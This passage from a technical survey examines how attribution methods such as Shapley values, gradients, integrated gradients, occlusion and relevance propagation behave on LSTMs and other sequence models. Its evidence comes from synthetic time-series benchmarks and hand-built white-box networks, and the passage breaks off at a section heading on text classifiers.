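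Conditional values avoid impossible histories but can credit information that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses only the country of a payment, and the currency always matches the country. An unusual country raises the score from an average of 0.1 to 0.9. Marginal values give the country the full 0.8. Conditional values give the country and the currency 0.4 each, because knowing the currency reveals the country. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this dilemma, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice should depend on the application. The marginal values of 0.8 and 0 are clearly more faithful to the network here, but in general computing them requires running the network on out-of-distribution inputs.

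A conditional distribution also has to be estimated, which can introduce new errors. In *DynSHAP*, Anokhina, Jürß and Liò (2026) tested both versions on two recurrent models that predict patients' survival from repeated measurements. On simulated patients, the conditional version halved the error for one model, from 0.0064 to 0.0032, but doubled it for the other, from 0.0135 to 0.0273, which was slightly worse than random scores. The reference values were also conditional, which should have favoured the conditional version.

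On real liver disease records, the marginal values credited the second model's predictions entirely to the last time step, while the conditional values gave more credit to earlier steps. Anokhina and colleagues warn that marginal values may overstate recent measurements. But this model feeds the last measurement directly into its output layers as well as through its recurrent part, so the emphasis on the last step may be partly correct.

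The same choice can reverse the result of a deletion test. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, ranked the cells of a time series by Shapley values and by PAX-TS, which changes one small part of the input at a time. In 27 comparisons on forecasting models, a third of them LSTMs, the Shapley ranking did better 24 times when averages replaced the deleted cells. With the rankings unchanged, it did better only 3 times when conditional averages replaced them.

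### Larger units and faster rivals

Some of the newest methods change the units that receive Shapley values. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables that depend on one another and splits each group's timeline where its statistical behaviour changes. Each block of variables and time then gets one Shapley value. In stock market data, for example, a block could hold the opening, low and closing prices over several days. Using blocks keeps related values together when the method removes them and leaves far fewer subsets to evaluate.

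Kim and Park deleted the highest-scoring cells and measured how much a bidirectional LSTM's error grew. Their method did best on all four datasets. On activity recognition from phone sensors, it scored 3.96, compared with 3.45 for the best rival and 2.29 for TimeSHAP. With a Mamba model, the corresponding scores were 3.79, 3.56 and 2.47. On heart recordings, the Mamba scores were nearly equal, with 1.29 for their method and 1.26 for the best rival.

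The comparison put TimeSHAP at a disadvantage because Kim and Park spread each of its event scores evenly over all the variables at that time step, so the scores could not show which variables were important. In a separate test on simulated data, the relevant signals were themselves blocks of variables and time, which Kim and Park acknowledge may favour their method.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark has the opposite bias. They planted signals in two single variables, centred on time steps 9 and 17. GroupSegment-SHAP placed the signals at steps 13 and 11.5 and did not rank the two variables first, because its groups mixed them with others. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which scores single cells, placed the signals at 9.4 and 16.4. The better unit to score depends on whether the network responds to single variables or to groups of them, which a user may not know in advance.

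*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) estimates importance without Shapley values. It slides the input window forward and measures how far a forecasting model's internal representation moves at each step, treating larger movements as more important. On weather data, it took 15 seconds, compared with 133 for TimeSHAP.

Their main measure is the share of forecast steps at which replacing the top-ranked inputs has a large enough effect compared with replacing other inputs. On weather data, NVExplain scored 96%, compared with 65% for TimeSHAP. The two tied at 99% on one of the other three datasets. On influenza data, integrated gradients scored 76%, ahead of NVExplain at 67% and TimeSHAP at 44%. The researchers designed this measure, but NVExplain also beat TimeSHAP on all four datasets on a more common deletion score.

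These results may not carry over to the fraud network, since the forecasting model was not recurrent. A change in a model's internal representation also need not affect its output. For example, a login could change the network's hidden state without changing the payment's score.

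## Signals early in a time series: why gradients miss them

When an LSTM classifies a long time series, the gradient heatmap of its decision is often blank except for the last few steps. The network may have lost the information from earlier steps, in which case the heatmap is correct and the network needs a better design or better training. Alternatively, the network may still depend on those steps without the gradient showing it, in which case only the explanation method needs replacing.

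Real data rarely show whether gradients have missed an early signal, because nobody knows where the useful signal lies. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) therefore generated time series and placed the signal themselves for *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use "vanishing saliency" to mean the fading of gradient scores at steps long before the decision.

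### A product of derivatives

An early input can affect the class score only through the states that follow it. The chain rule therefore gives its gradient as a product with one factor for each later step:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial h_{k-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analysed this product in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* because it also controls how well a network can learn from early inputs. If each factor shrinks every vector to at most $\eta$ times its length, with $\eta$ below 1, the product shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{T-t}$.

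In an LSTM, each factor is a sum of several terms. The previous hidden state affects the three gates and the candidate content, and each of these terms contains a weight matrix. One more term comes from the old cell state, which the forget gate multiplies directly. Ismail and colleagues argue that the terms with weight matrices die out over many steps if the matrices' largest eigenvalues are below 1, which means roughly that repeated multiplication shrinks any vector. That leaves the forget gates:

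$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} \approx \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

Their version also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of $\tanh$ at every step. This overstates the fading, because the cell state reaches the next step without passing through either.

Small differences in the forget gate have large effects. A gate fixed at 0.9 leaves $0.9^{50} = 0.005$ of the gradient after 50 steps, while a gate fixed at 0.99 leaves 0.605.

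The product of forget gates that shrinks the gradient also shrinks the content of the memory, so with a gate of 0.9 only 0.5% of what step $t$ wrote remains after 50 steps. A gradient near zero then fairly describes a network that has almost forgotten the step, so forget gates alone can't make the gradient miss a signal that the network still remembers.

### Remembering without a gradient

A network can retain an early input while the gradient vanishes if its state settles into one of several stable values. One example is a single hidden unit with $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and $h_0 = 0$, where the first input is either 1 or −1 and the next nine are all 0. The unit settles at 0.957 if the first input is 1 and at −0.957 if it is −1.

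At step 10, the output still shows the sign of the first input perfectly, but the gradient for that input is only about 0.0000001. The unit has reached a flat part of $\tanh$, where each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, so a slightly larger or smaller first input would barely change the final value.

Pascanu and colleagues describe such a state as close to an attractor, a state that nearby states move towards. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) explains that attractors can also serve as memory. If a network has only one attractor, its state drifts back there whatever the early inputs were, so information about them is lost. With several attractors, the network can store information in which one its state has entered, and small disturbances won't erase it. Gradients can vanish in both cases, so a vanishing gradient doesn't show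 whether the network has lost the early information or stored it very stably.

A larger change to the input can reveal an early signal that the gradient misses. Replacing the first input with 0 takes the output from 0.957 to 0, so occlusion gives that input full credit. Integrated gradients also does so in theory, but nearly all of the change in output happens while the input rises from 0 to 0.01, so a sum over 50 evenly spaced points would be far from the correct total.

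### The same signal in three places

Each series in the 2019 test had 100 features and 100 time steps, filled with random noise of standard deviation 1. Ismail and colleagues added 1 to a block of cells in one class and subtracted 1 from the same block in the other, so the classes differed only in that block. The block covered the first 30 steps in one dataset, steps 30 to 70 in another and the last 30 steps in a third.

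| Network | Early: accuracy | Early: overlap | Middle: accuracy | Middle: overlap | Late: accuracy | Late: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% | 0.000 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.019 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% | 0.000 | 53.2% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.013 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9% | 0.002 | 100% | 0.001 | 100% | 0.002 |

The overlap score compares the heatmap's values $R_i$ with the absolute values of the input:

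$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

A blank heatmap scores 0, and gradients that are in the right place but very small score near 0. Even a heatmap that marked exactly the right cells would score well below 1, because the noise cells also have non-zero values. The score is therefore more useful for comparing heatmaps than for judging a single one.

With the signal block in the middle of the series, the LSTM was right 98.6% of the time, so it must have used the block. The gradient missed the block entirely, with an overlap of 0.000.

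When the signal came early, the LSTM was 53.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned almost nothing from the block, so a heatmap that leaves the block blank may be entirely faithful. Ismail and colleagues use a heatmap from this dataset as an example of vanishing saliency, but it illustrates a network that never learned to retain the early signal, probably because the same product of derivatives shrank the gradients during training.

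Even in the middle dataset, a faithful heatmap doesn't have to highlight the whole block. If ten features carried the signal, their average at a single time step would separate the classes 99.9% of the time, so the LSTM could have relied on only the last step or two of the block. But a faithful heatmap should still highlight some part of it.

The bidirectional LSTM's accuracy was near chance on the early and middle datasets, so its blank heatmaps there are not evidence against gradient saliency. The low accuracy on the early dataset is surprising, because the backward half processes the early steps last and should detect an early signal easily. This could be because the classifier used both halves' states at the final time step, where the backward half has processed only one element.

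Max pooling gives the classifier the largest value that each hidden unit reached at any step. With it, the LSTM learned the early signal almost perfectly, but the overlap was still only 0.002. The overlap was equally low for the late signal, so distance in time can't be the main cause. Pooling sends each unit's gradient back only from the step where that unit peaked, which probably leaves most of the block without a score.

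The researchers computed only plain gradients, using them to represent the more complex gradient methods. As the one-unit example shows, a result for plain gradients may not apply to integrated gradients.

### Giving the gradient a shorter path

Ismail and colleagues proposed changing the LSTM so that early inputs no longer have to pass through every later step. In their input-cell attention, the LSTM reads a summary of all the inputs so far, instead of only the current one. Let $X_t$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs up to step $t$. The summary is

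$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t .$$

The network learns the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. Each row of $A_t$ holds one weight per step, and the weights in a row add up to 1, so each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs. In the experiments, the rows of $M_t$ were averaged into a single vector before being passed to the LSTM. At the last step, the summary covers every input directly, so the gradient has a path that skips the long product.

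The modified LSTM, which uses input-cell attention, reached 100% accuracy on all three datasets, with overlaps of 0.103, 0.124 and 0.110 for the early, middle and late signals. An alternative, in which the classifier reads weighted averages of the hidden states, also reached 100% but had overlaps of less than 0.05. When the block's position varied from one series to the next, the alternative stayed at 100% accuracy, while the LSTM with input-cell attention fell to 77.6%.

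These heatmaps explain the modified network rather than the original LSTM. The difference is clearest on the early dataset, where the original had learned almost nothing and the modified network made no mistakes. A heatmap that marks the early block is therefore correct only for the modified network. Training a replacement can't explain a decision that an existing LSTM has already made.

The researchers' test on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project gives some evidence about the original LSTM too. The scans record activity in different brain regions while a person performs a task, and the network has to identify the task. Each series ends with a rest period, and networks trained on rest periods alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the measurements that scored in the top 10% in the LSTM's heatmaps came from the rest period.

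Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%. Removing the tenth that scored highest in the modified network's heatmaps lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6% and the modified network's by 9.5%. The original LSTM therefore depended on measurements that its own heatmap had missed, which is good evidence that the gradient method can miss important inputs in real data. The gradient could still measure sensitivity correctly, since small changes during the rest period may well have changed the output most.

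### Seventy datasets

A larger study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), removed most of the ambiguity about forgetful networks by reporting results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. It combined ten signal patterns with seven kinds of background noise to make 70 datasets, in which each series had 50 features and 50 steps. Some signals filled a large block, others took up only a few steps or features, and some changed position from one series to the next.

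"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" tested ten attribution methods on an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network, which has no hidden state to carry forward. Six of the methods, including plain and integrated gradients, work backwards through the network. Another three blank out or shuffle parts of the input, and the last estimates Shapley values by sampling.

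The researchers masked the highest-scoring cells and measured how much accuracy fell. Because they had generated the background themselves, they could replace masked cells with fresh values from the same process and avoid out-of-distribution inputs. For the LSTM, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as when they masked cells at random, whichever method supplied the scores.

The gradient's insensitivity to early steps can't fully explain the LSTM's result, because the methods that change the input failed on it too. Redundancy may be part of the explanation. If 900 cells carry the same signal, blanking one hardly changes the output, and masking hundreds may leave enough for a correct answer. But the convolutional network's accuracy dropped steeply on the same datasets when the researchers masked by gradient, so the data alone don't explain the LSTM's result.

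Across the four networks, the methods often found the right time steps but could not pick out the right features within them. If a step contained signal, nearly all 50 features at that step got high scores. For plain gradients in an LSTM, this may be partly because all the features at a step share the same path to the output, so anything that strengthens or weakens the gradient along that path affects every feature at once. Ismail and colleagues call the exact mechanism an open question.

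They also found that a steep drop in accuracy was poor evidence of a good heatmap. In most cases, the methods with the steepest drops had the lowest precision and recall. Precision is the share of the high scores that falls on the signal, and recall is the share of the signal that gets high scores.

Consistent scores can mislead in a similar way. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed real recordings at different positions within longer, noisy series and compared the scores each recording received. For heart recordings, the integrated-gradients scores had an average correlation across positions of 0.995 for an LSTM and 0.453 for a transformer. The LSTM's heatmaps agreed because they marked only the last time steps. Two methods that change the input also emphasized those steps, which suggests that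 these LSTMs did rely on the end of the series.

### Retraining the network or rescaling the scores

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, tried to improve heatmaps by changing how the network learns. At each training step, their procedure finds the $k$ cells with the lowest gradients and replaces them with random values. The network then minimises

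$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\mathbf{x}) \,\|\, f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for missing the correct class $y$, and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ is the altered input. The second term measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The network thus learns to ignore cells whose gradients are already low.

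A repeat of the experiment placed the signal early, in the middle or late in the series. With ordinary training, precision and recall rose as the signal moved later, and with the new procedure this trend disappeared. An LSTM that had failed to learn the early signal would produce the same trend under ordinary training, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the procedure corrects a failure of the explanation method.

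The results on ten datasets from the 2020 benchmark are more informative, because every LSTM was at least 99% accurate on them with either kind of training. The table shows average differences from a random heatmap, so a negative number means worse than random.

| LSTM heatmaps | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
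| Gradient | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.083 | −0.024 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

Recall improved, but precision stayed below random even with the better method. This could happen if scores gather at the last steps, after the signal has ended. For the LSTM with input-cell attention, the precision of integrated gradients was already 0.188 above random with ordinary training, and guided training raised it to 0.245 above random.

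On film reviews, guided training made a bidirectional LSTM's highest-scoring words matter more. Removing them lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.240, compared with 0.200 with plain gradients. Accuracy rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.8%. But guided training is open to the same objection as input-cell attention, because it produces a new network and leaves the old one unexplained. It also rewards the network for having gradients that single out the cells it needs. This may be a good reason to use it when building a network from scratch, but the better heatmaps don't show that gradients describe ordinary networks well.

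Temporal saliency rescaling, which Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the network unchanged. It works on top of any attribution method $R$:

1. Compute the heatmap of the original series.
2. For each time step, set all its features to zero, compute the heatmap again and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The total is the step's relevance, $\Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.
3. At each step whose relevance exceeds a threshold, mask one feature at a time and add up the changes in the same way, to get $\Delta_i^{\text{feature}}$. At the other steps, this value is zero.
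4. Multiply the two: $R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_i^{\text{feature}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$.

The method measures how masking an input changes the heatmap rather than the output, so it can reveal an input that the original heatmap missed. In the one-unit example, setting the first input to 0 keeps the unit at 0, where $\tanh$ is steep. The gradient for the last input then rises from 0.08 to 1, and the earlier gradients change even more. The other nine inputs are already 0, so masking them changes nothing. Rescaling would therefore give all the credit to the first input, whose gradient was almost zero.

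With 50 time steps and 50 features, rescaling requires about 300 extra heatmaps if a tenth of the steps pass the threshold. A variant that scores steps and features independently requires 100.

For the convolutional network, rescaling plain gradients raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the signal was in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The researchers also saw clearer heatmaps with other architectures, except when they started from a method that adds noise to the input. The measured gains are weak evidence for LSTMs because they are moderate and come from a convolutional network, which lacks the LSTM's long chain of states.

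*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) lists several later alternatives, including Dynamask, which learns a mask that varies smoothly over time, and WinIT, which adds up the effects of removing a feature over a window of steps. The paper objects that rescaling still returns a map of separate cells without grouping them into larger patterns.

### Tests since 2025

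Recent benchmarks are more favourable to integrated gradients on recurrent networks. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on hospital records: a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They trained each model on three tasks, including predicting death and length of stay. They scored attributions by removing high-ranked features and, separately, low-ranked ones.

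Integrated gradients outperformed random scores in all nine combinations of model and task. LIME did worse than random scores in three, but Fan and colleagues gave it only 200 samples per explanation, far fewer than the usual 5,000. The most faithful method overall combined attention weights with gradients, so it could not explain the plain StageNet, which has no attention. Adding attention to StageNet left its performance about the same on most measures, but its F1 score on a rare complication of diabetes fell from 0.168 to 0.057.

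The type of network still affects the results. *ShapeX* (2025) tested attribution methods on an LSTM and two other classifiers and found that the scores of existing methods varied considerably with the classifier, while those of its own method were stable. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), an existing method that looks for changes that would alter a decision did worse with an LSTM than with a convolutional network. The Python package *xaitimesynth* (2026) has also made it easier to run synthetic tests with known answers.

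A heatmap may also emphasise the end of a sequence correctly, because recent events matter most in the task. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated-gradients scores on two recommendation datasets. The scores were spread evenly over time when a convolutional network predicted whether someone would keep watching a short video, but peaked at the end when the task was to predict the next film someone would choose. Since the same method gave both profiles, the researchers attribute the late peak to the task. None of their models was recurrent, but the comparison would work just as well for an LSTM.

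There is direct evidence that state-space models such as Mamba do forget early inputs. Their update is linear in the old state, so a single layer has no stable values in which to hold a memory, and when the gradient fades, the memory has faded too. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that an input's influence on a layer's later outputs shrinks exponentially with distance when the entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1, as they do in Mamba.

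In one experiment, several models read small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and classified each image after the last pixel. Adding noise to the first 32 pixels lowered Mamba's accuracy only from 67.4% to 65.8%, but adding it to the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. Noise in the first 32 pixels lowered a transformer's accuracy from 58.0% to 44.7%, so those pixels held useful information. Mamba barely used them, so a gradient heatmap that left them nearly blank for Mamba would be faithful.

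To remedy this, Wang and colleagues fix one channel of $A_t$ at 1, so that its state never decays, and another at 0, so that it carries nothing over from earlier steps. This change improved the models' recall of distant items.

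## Hand-built networks: attributions checked against known workings

As with the time series, a network may use only part of the signal planted in its data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The classifier reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful attribution would have left out those in the centre.

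In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) chose every weight of several LSTMs by hand, so that the computation was known in advance. Hao then applied to these networks occlusion, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation. The networks solved their tasks perfectly, but all five methods failed to produce the expected explanations.

### Counting, pairs and brackets

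In the counting task, the network decides whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. In the subsequence task, the strings use the letters a to d, and the answer is True if the two letters of ab, bc, cd or dc appear in that order, with any number of letters between them. In the bracket task, the network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. For example, the answer after "([" is "]".

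The counting network keeps a counter in its memory. The bracket network keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the latest on top. Hao built two networks for the subsequence task. One uses counters, and the other simulates a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads.

### The counter, letter by letter

The counting network has a single memory cell, and its gates stay almost fully open. Each a adds a fixed amount $v$ to the cell and each b subtracts it:

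$$c_t = c_{t-1} + \tanh\big(u\,(x_{t,a} - x_{t,b})\big), \qquad v = \tanh u, \qquad h_t = \tanh c_t$$

The entry $x_{t,a}$ is 1 if letter $t$ is an a and 0 otherwise, and $x_{t,b}$ is defined the same way for b. After the last letter, the score for True is $h_T$ and the score for False is fixed at $\tanh(v)/2$. The cell holds at least $v$ if there are more a's than b's, and zero or less otherwise, so the correct answer always gets the higher score.

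Take the string "aab" with $v = 0.5$. The cell goes from 0.5 to 1.0 and back to 0.5. The score for True is $\tanh 0.5 = 0.462$ and the score for False is 0.231, so the answer is True. The five methods then give these scores for True:

| Method | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, summed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.324 | 0.324 | −0.324 |
| Occlusion | 0.462 | 0.462 | −0.299 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.462 | 0.462 | −0.462 |
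| Relevance propagation | 0.462 | 0.462 | −0.462 |

Four of the methods show the a's supporting the answer and the b opposing it. The plain gradient is zero for every letter of every string because Hao adds the signed derivatives for the two entries of each letter's vector, and raising the a-entry has an equal and opposite effect to raising the b-entry. Squaring the derivatives, as in the film-review test, would stop them from cancelling, but every letter of a string would get the same score.

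### One rule, two heatmaps

The counter network for the subsequence task has seven counters. Four count the letters, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete one of the listed pairs. After "aacb", the counter for b's that follow an a is one, so the answer is True.

The finite-state network has one hidden unit for each combination of a state and the letter just read, and only one unit is on at a time. The forget gate clears the cell at every step, so the network keeps information about earlier letters only through the current state.

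Both networks classify every string correctly, but occlusion, which replaces a letter with a vector of zeros, gives very different results for them. The table shows whether zeroing each letter of "aacb" changes the answer to False.

| Network | a | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | no | no | no | yes |
| Finite-state machine | no | yes | yes | yes |

The counter network ignores blanks. In the finite-state network, a blank matches no combination of state and letter, so every unit switches off. The units are also all off at the start, so a blank erases everything before it. Blanking the c therefore leaves only the final b to determine the output, and the c gets full credit for the answer even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

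Hao compared the heatmaps on the subsequence task by deleting the highest-scoring letters of a string until the answer changed to False. On average, this required deleting 42.7% of the string with the best possible choice of letters and 96.1% with random choice. Random deletion has to remove so much because even three or four remaining letters often contain one of the pairs.

Integrated gradients needed 47.5% on the counter network, which is close to the best possible, but 94.9% on the finite-state network, hardly better than random. Occlusion needed 52.6% on the finite-state network, despite its odd treatment of blanks. It assigns credit to the last pair in the string and the letters that follow, so it at least points to letters whose deletion breaks up a pair.

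This removal test is more trustworthy than the ones on film reviews, because deleting letters from a string always leaves another valid string. Zhang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar inputs affect such tests, using hand-built image networks that count pixels of certain colours. One version behaves erratically when an image contains an unfamiliar colour. The rank correlation between a deletion test's ranking of attribution methods and the true ranking was 0.61 without the erratic behaviour and 0.47 with it. For a test that inserts pixels, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

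### Why the axiom survives

Different heatmaps for networks that always agree seem to contradict implementation invariance, an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in support of integrated gradients. It requires identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that attribution means dividing credit for an output among the inputs, and that this definition does not involve how the network computes the output.

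Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative however one breaks a function into steps. Integrated gradients averages gradients, so it satisfies the axiom too. Relevance propagation does not, because it replaces derivatives with ratios of finite amounts, for which the chain rule fails in general.

Hao's result does not strictly violate the axiom, because "all inputs" covers more than strings. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the precise condition that an attribution may depend only on the mathematical mapping from the model's domain to its range. An LSTM's domain contains every sequence of real vectors, including blanks and letter vectors scaled by half. Hao's two networks agree on strings but differ on other inputs, so they are different functions.

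Between the baseline input and "aacb", integrated gradients takes nearly all its gradients at sequences in which each letter has only a fraction of its normal strength, such as a tenth or a half. At reduced strength, an "a" still adds a little to a counter, but it may not switch on any unit of the finite-state network. These sequences determine the heatmap, even though they don't matter to someone who only ever gives the network text.

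Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, produced the same effect on purpose. They set the weights of 14 networks by hand so that each detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule. For one of these groups, integrated gradients ranked the right atoms above all others in every molecule tested. They then built another network for the same group, with extra layers that only pass signals through neighbouring atoms. This network gave the same answers, but integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.60% of molecules. Most of the errors were small, since the average ranking score was still 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

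The baseline also lies in this outer region. In Zhang and colleagues' images, the background is a very dark grey. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the faithfulness test with that grey as the baseline but failed it with black, a common default.

A method that runs the network only on real strings and uses only its decisions, as the decision-only version of LIMSSE does, would have to give Hao's two networks the same heatmap. Identical heatmaps are not necessarily desirable, since under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness two different processes may deserve different explanations. But a reader learns nothing useful about states or counters from a c with full credit.

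### When the gates saturate

Hao's gates work as switches because the sums inside them are far from zero. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 at 0 and about 0.00005 at 10. At 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds $\sigma$ to exactly 1 and its slope to exactly 0. In the bracket network the gradients were zero, so plain gradients and gradient times input gave scores of zero. Replacing the last open bracket with one of the other type would change the prediction, but a very small change to its vector has no effect on the output.

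Matuszek and colleagues saw a similar collapse in their molecule networks. Plain gradients and gradient times input ranked atoms no better than chance when the output levelled off at 1, but both averaged about 0.97 when the output could keep growing. Integrated gradients averaged 0.999 even when the output levelled off, so it usually works despite saturation, as its inventors intended.

Saturation can also affect relevance propagation, even though this method does not multiply by slopes. As Hao pushed the gates closer to fully open or closed, the share of cases with blank scores rose from 0.2% to 99.8%.

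The string "ab" in the counting network shows one way this can happen. With perfectly open gates, the a adds 0.5 and the b removes it, so the final score for True is exactly 0. Relevance propagation starts from that score, so it has nothing to pass back and both letters get 0. If each gate is at 0.99 instead, a little of the a leaks away before the b arrives, and the final score is −0.005. With a small enough $\epsilon$, relevance propagation then gives the a 0.485 and the b −0.490. These values describe well how the letters offset each other, so the heatmap is better for the slightly leaky counter than for the perfect one.

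### The two a's in "aacb"

The right heatmap is harder to state for "aacb" than for the earlier examples. Deleting either a leaves "acb", which still contains ab, so the answer remains True. Deleting both leaves "cb", and the answer changes to False. It is therefore unclear whether each a should count as important.

By the test of removal, neither a matters, because removing one leaves the other. The b would then be the only letter that mattered, even though a string with no a would not have passed. Mueller (2024) discusses this problem in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, using an example from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. By the test of removal, neither rock broke the bottle, which is hard to accept. Mueller is writing about the parts inside a network, which researchers also switch off one at a time, so they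 can miss parts that have a backup. The argument applies equally to removing letters from a string.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) takes the opposite view to the removal test. It constructs images in which either of two features is enough for the prediction, and requires a good method to give them equal credit. Shapley values do this. For "aacb", counting True as 1 and False as 0, they give each "a" 1/6, the "b" 2/3 and the "c" 0.

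Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that such cases have more than one correct explanation. They imagine a model that rates the taste of a beer at 0.6 after reading "Tastes good, refreshing", where either adjective would be enough. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "Tastes" and 0.1 for each adjective, the same proportions as for the b and the two a's. As with the fraud alert, the values don't show whether the model needs both adjectives or only one.

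As an alternative, they consider minimal sufficient subsets. Such a subset is a set of inputs that produces the prediction on its own but would no longer do so if any input were removed. "Tastes good" is one and "Tastes refreshing" is another. For "aacb", the two subsets are the first a with the b and the second a with the b. Listing both shows that either a is enough alongside the b, which a single row of scores can't show. However, many methods of this kind return only one subset, and a reader who sees only the first a and the b may wrongly conclude that the second a didn't matter.

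The inner workings could also break the tie. In the counter network, the a's contribute equally, since each adds one to the count. In the finite-state machine, the first a moves the machine to the state for "an a has come" and the second leaves it there. Mueller calls this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it had the first been absent. On this view, the first a deserves all the credit in the finite-state machine but only half in the counter network, although both networks follow the same rule.

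As with the capped scorer, the best answer depends on the reader's purpose. If the reader wants to change the decision with one edit, removal correctly rules out both a's, but equal credit better describes the evidence available to the network. Scores for combinations of letters could express the redundancy directly. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) uses formal languages, the kind of task Hao used, to evaluate methods that produce such scores.

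### Would training produce such a network?

One objection is that nobody uses hand-built LSTMs and that trained ones are less extreme. There is good evidence that trained ones are less extreme. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* observes that the gates of an ordinary LSTM are soft and only partly control the flow of information. When a gate is half open, gradients vanish less abruptly, and redundant inputs are easier to find because removing one still shifts the output slightly. Mueller concedes that in large language models, too, several causes of the same effect usually add together, and each has a measurable influence.

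Training also doesn't seem to find perfect counters. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compared a hand-built LSTM with trained ones on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The hand-built network was right on every test string, up to 1,500 of each letter. The best trained network first failed at 73 of each, just beyond the 71 in its longest validation strings. More training would not necessarily have helped, because the perfect counter is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with the common penalties on large weights. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (2023) lists earlier experiments in which LSTMs did not learn an exact counter, although in theory they could have held one.

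Hao replies that users can't know what a trained network computes, so they can't know whether a method will fail on it. They can't tell from its accuracy, because Hao's two subsequence networks are equally accurate, and *Towards Binary-Valued Gates* reports that training can push gates towards 0 or 1 with no loss of performance. Camburu and colleagues add that trained networks sometimes do rely on simple combinations of inputs, so problems found in simple models are likely to persist in complex ones.

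The reply is sound against the claim that a method works on every LSTM, since one counterexample refutes it. Zhang and colleagues design their test to refute such claims, and admit that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. But counterexamples provide little evidence of how often a method fails in practice, and Matuszek and colleagues call the frequency of failures in trained networks an open question.

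Users can also do more than Hao suggests. Anyone with access to the weights can record the gate values on their own data and see how many are close to 0 or 1. Finding out whether a network counts or moves between states is much harder, though researchers can sometimes extract a finite-state machine from a trained network. An easier precaution is to compare blanking an element with deleting it. In the finite-state network, blanking the c of "aacb" changes the answer but deleting it does not, a clear sign that the score comes from the blank rather than the c.

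## Disagreeing methods and planted shortcuts in text classifiers

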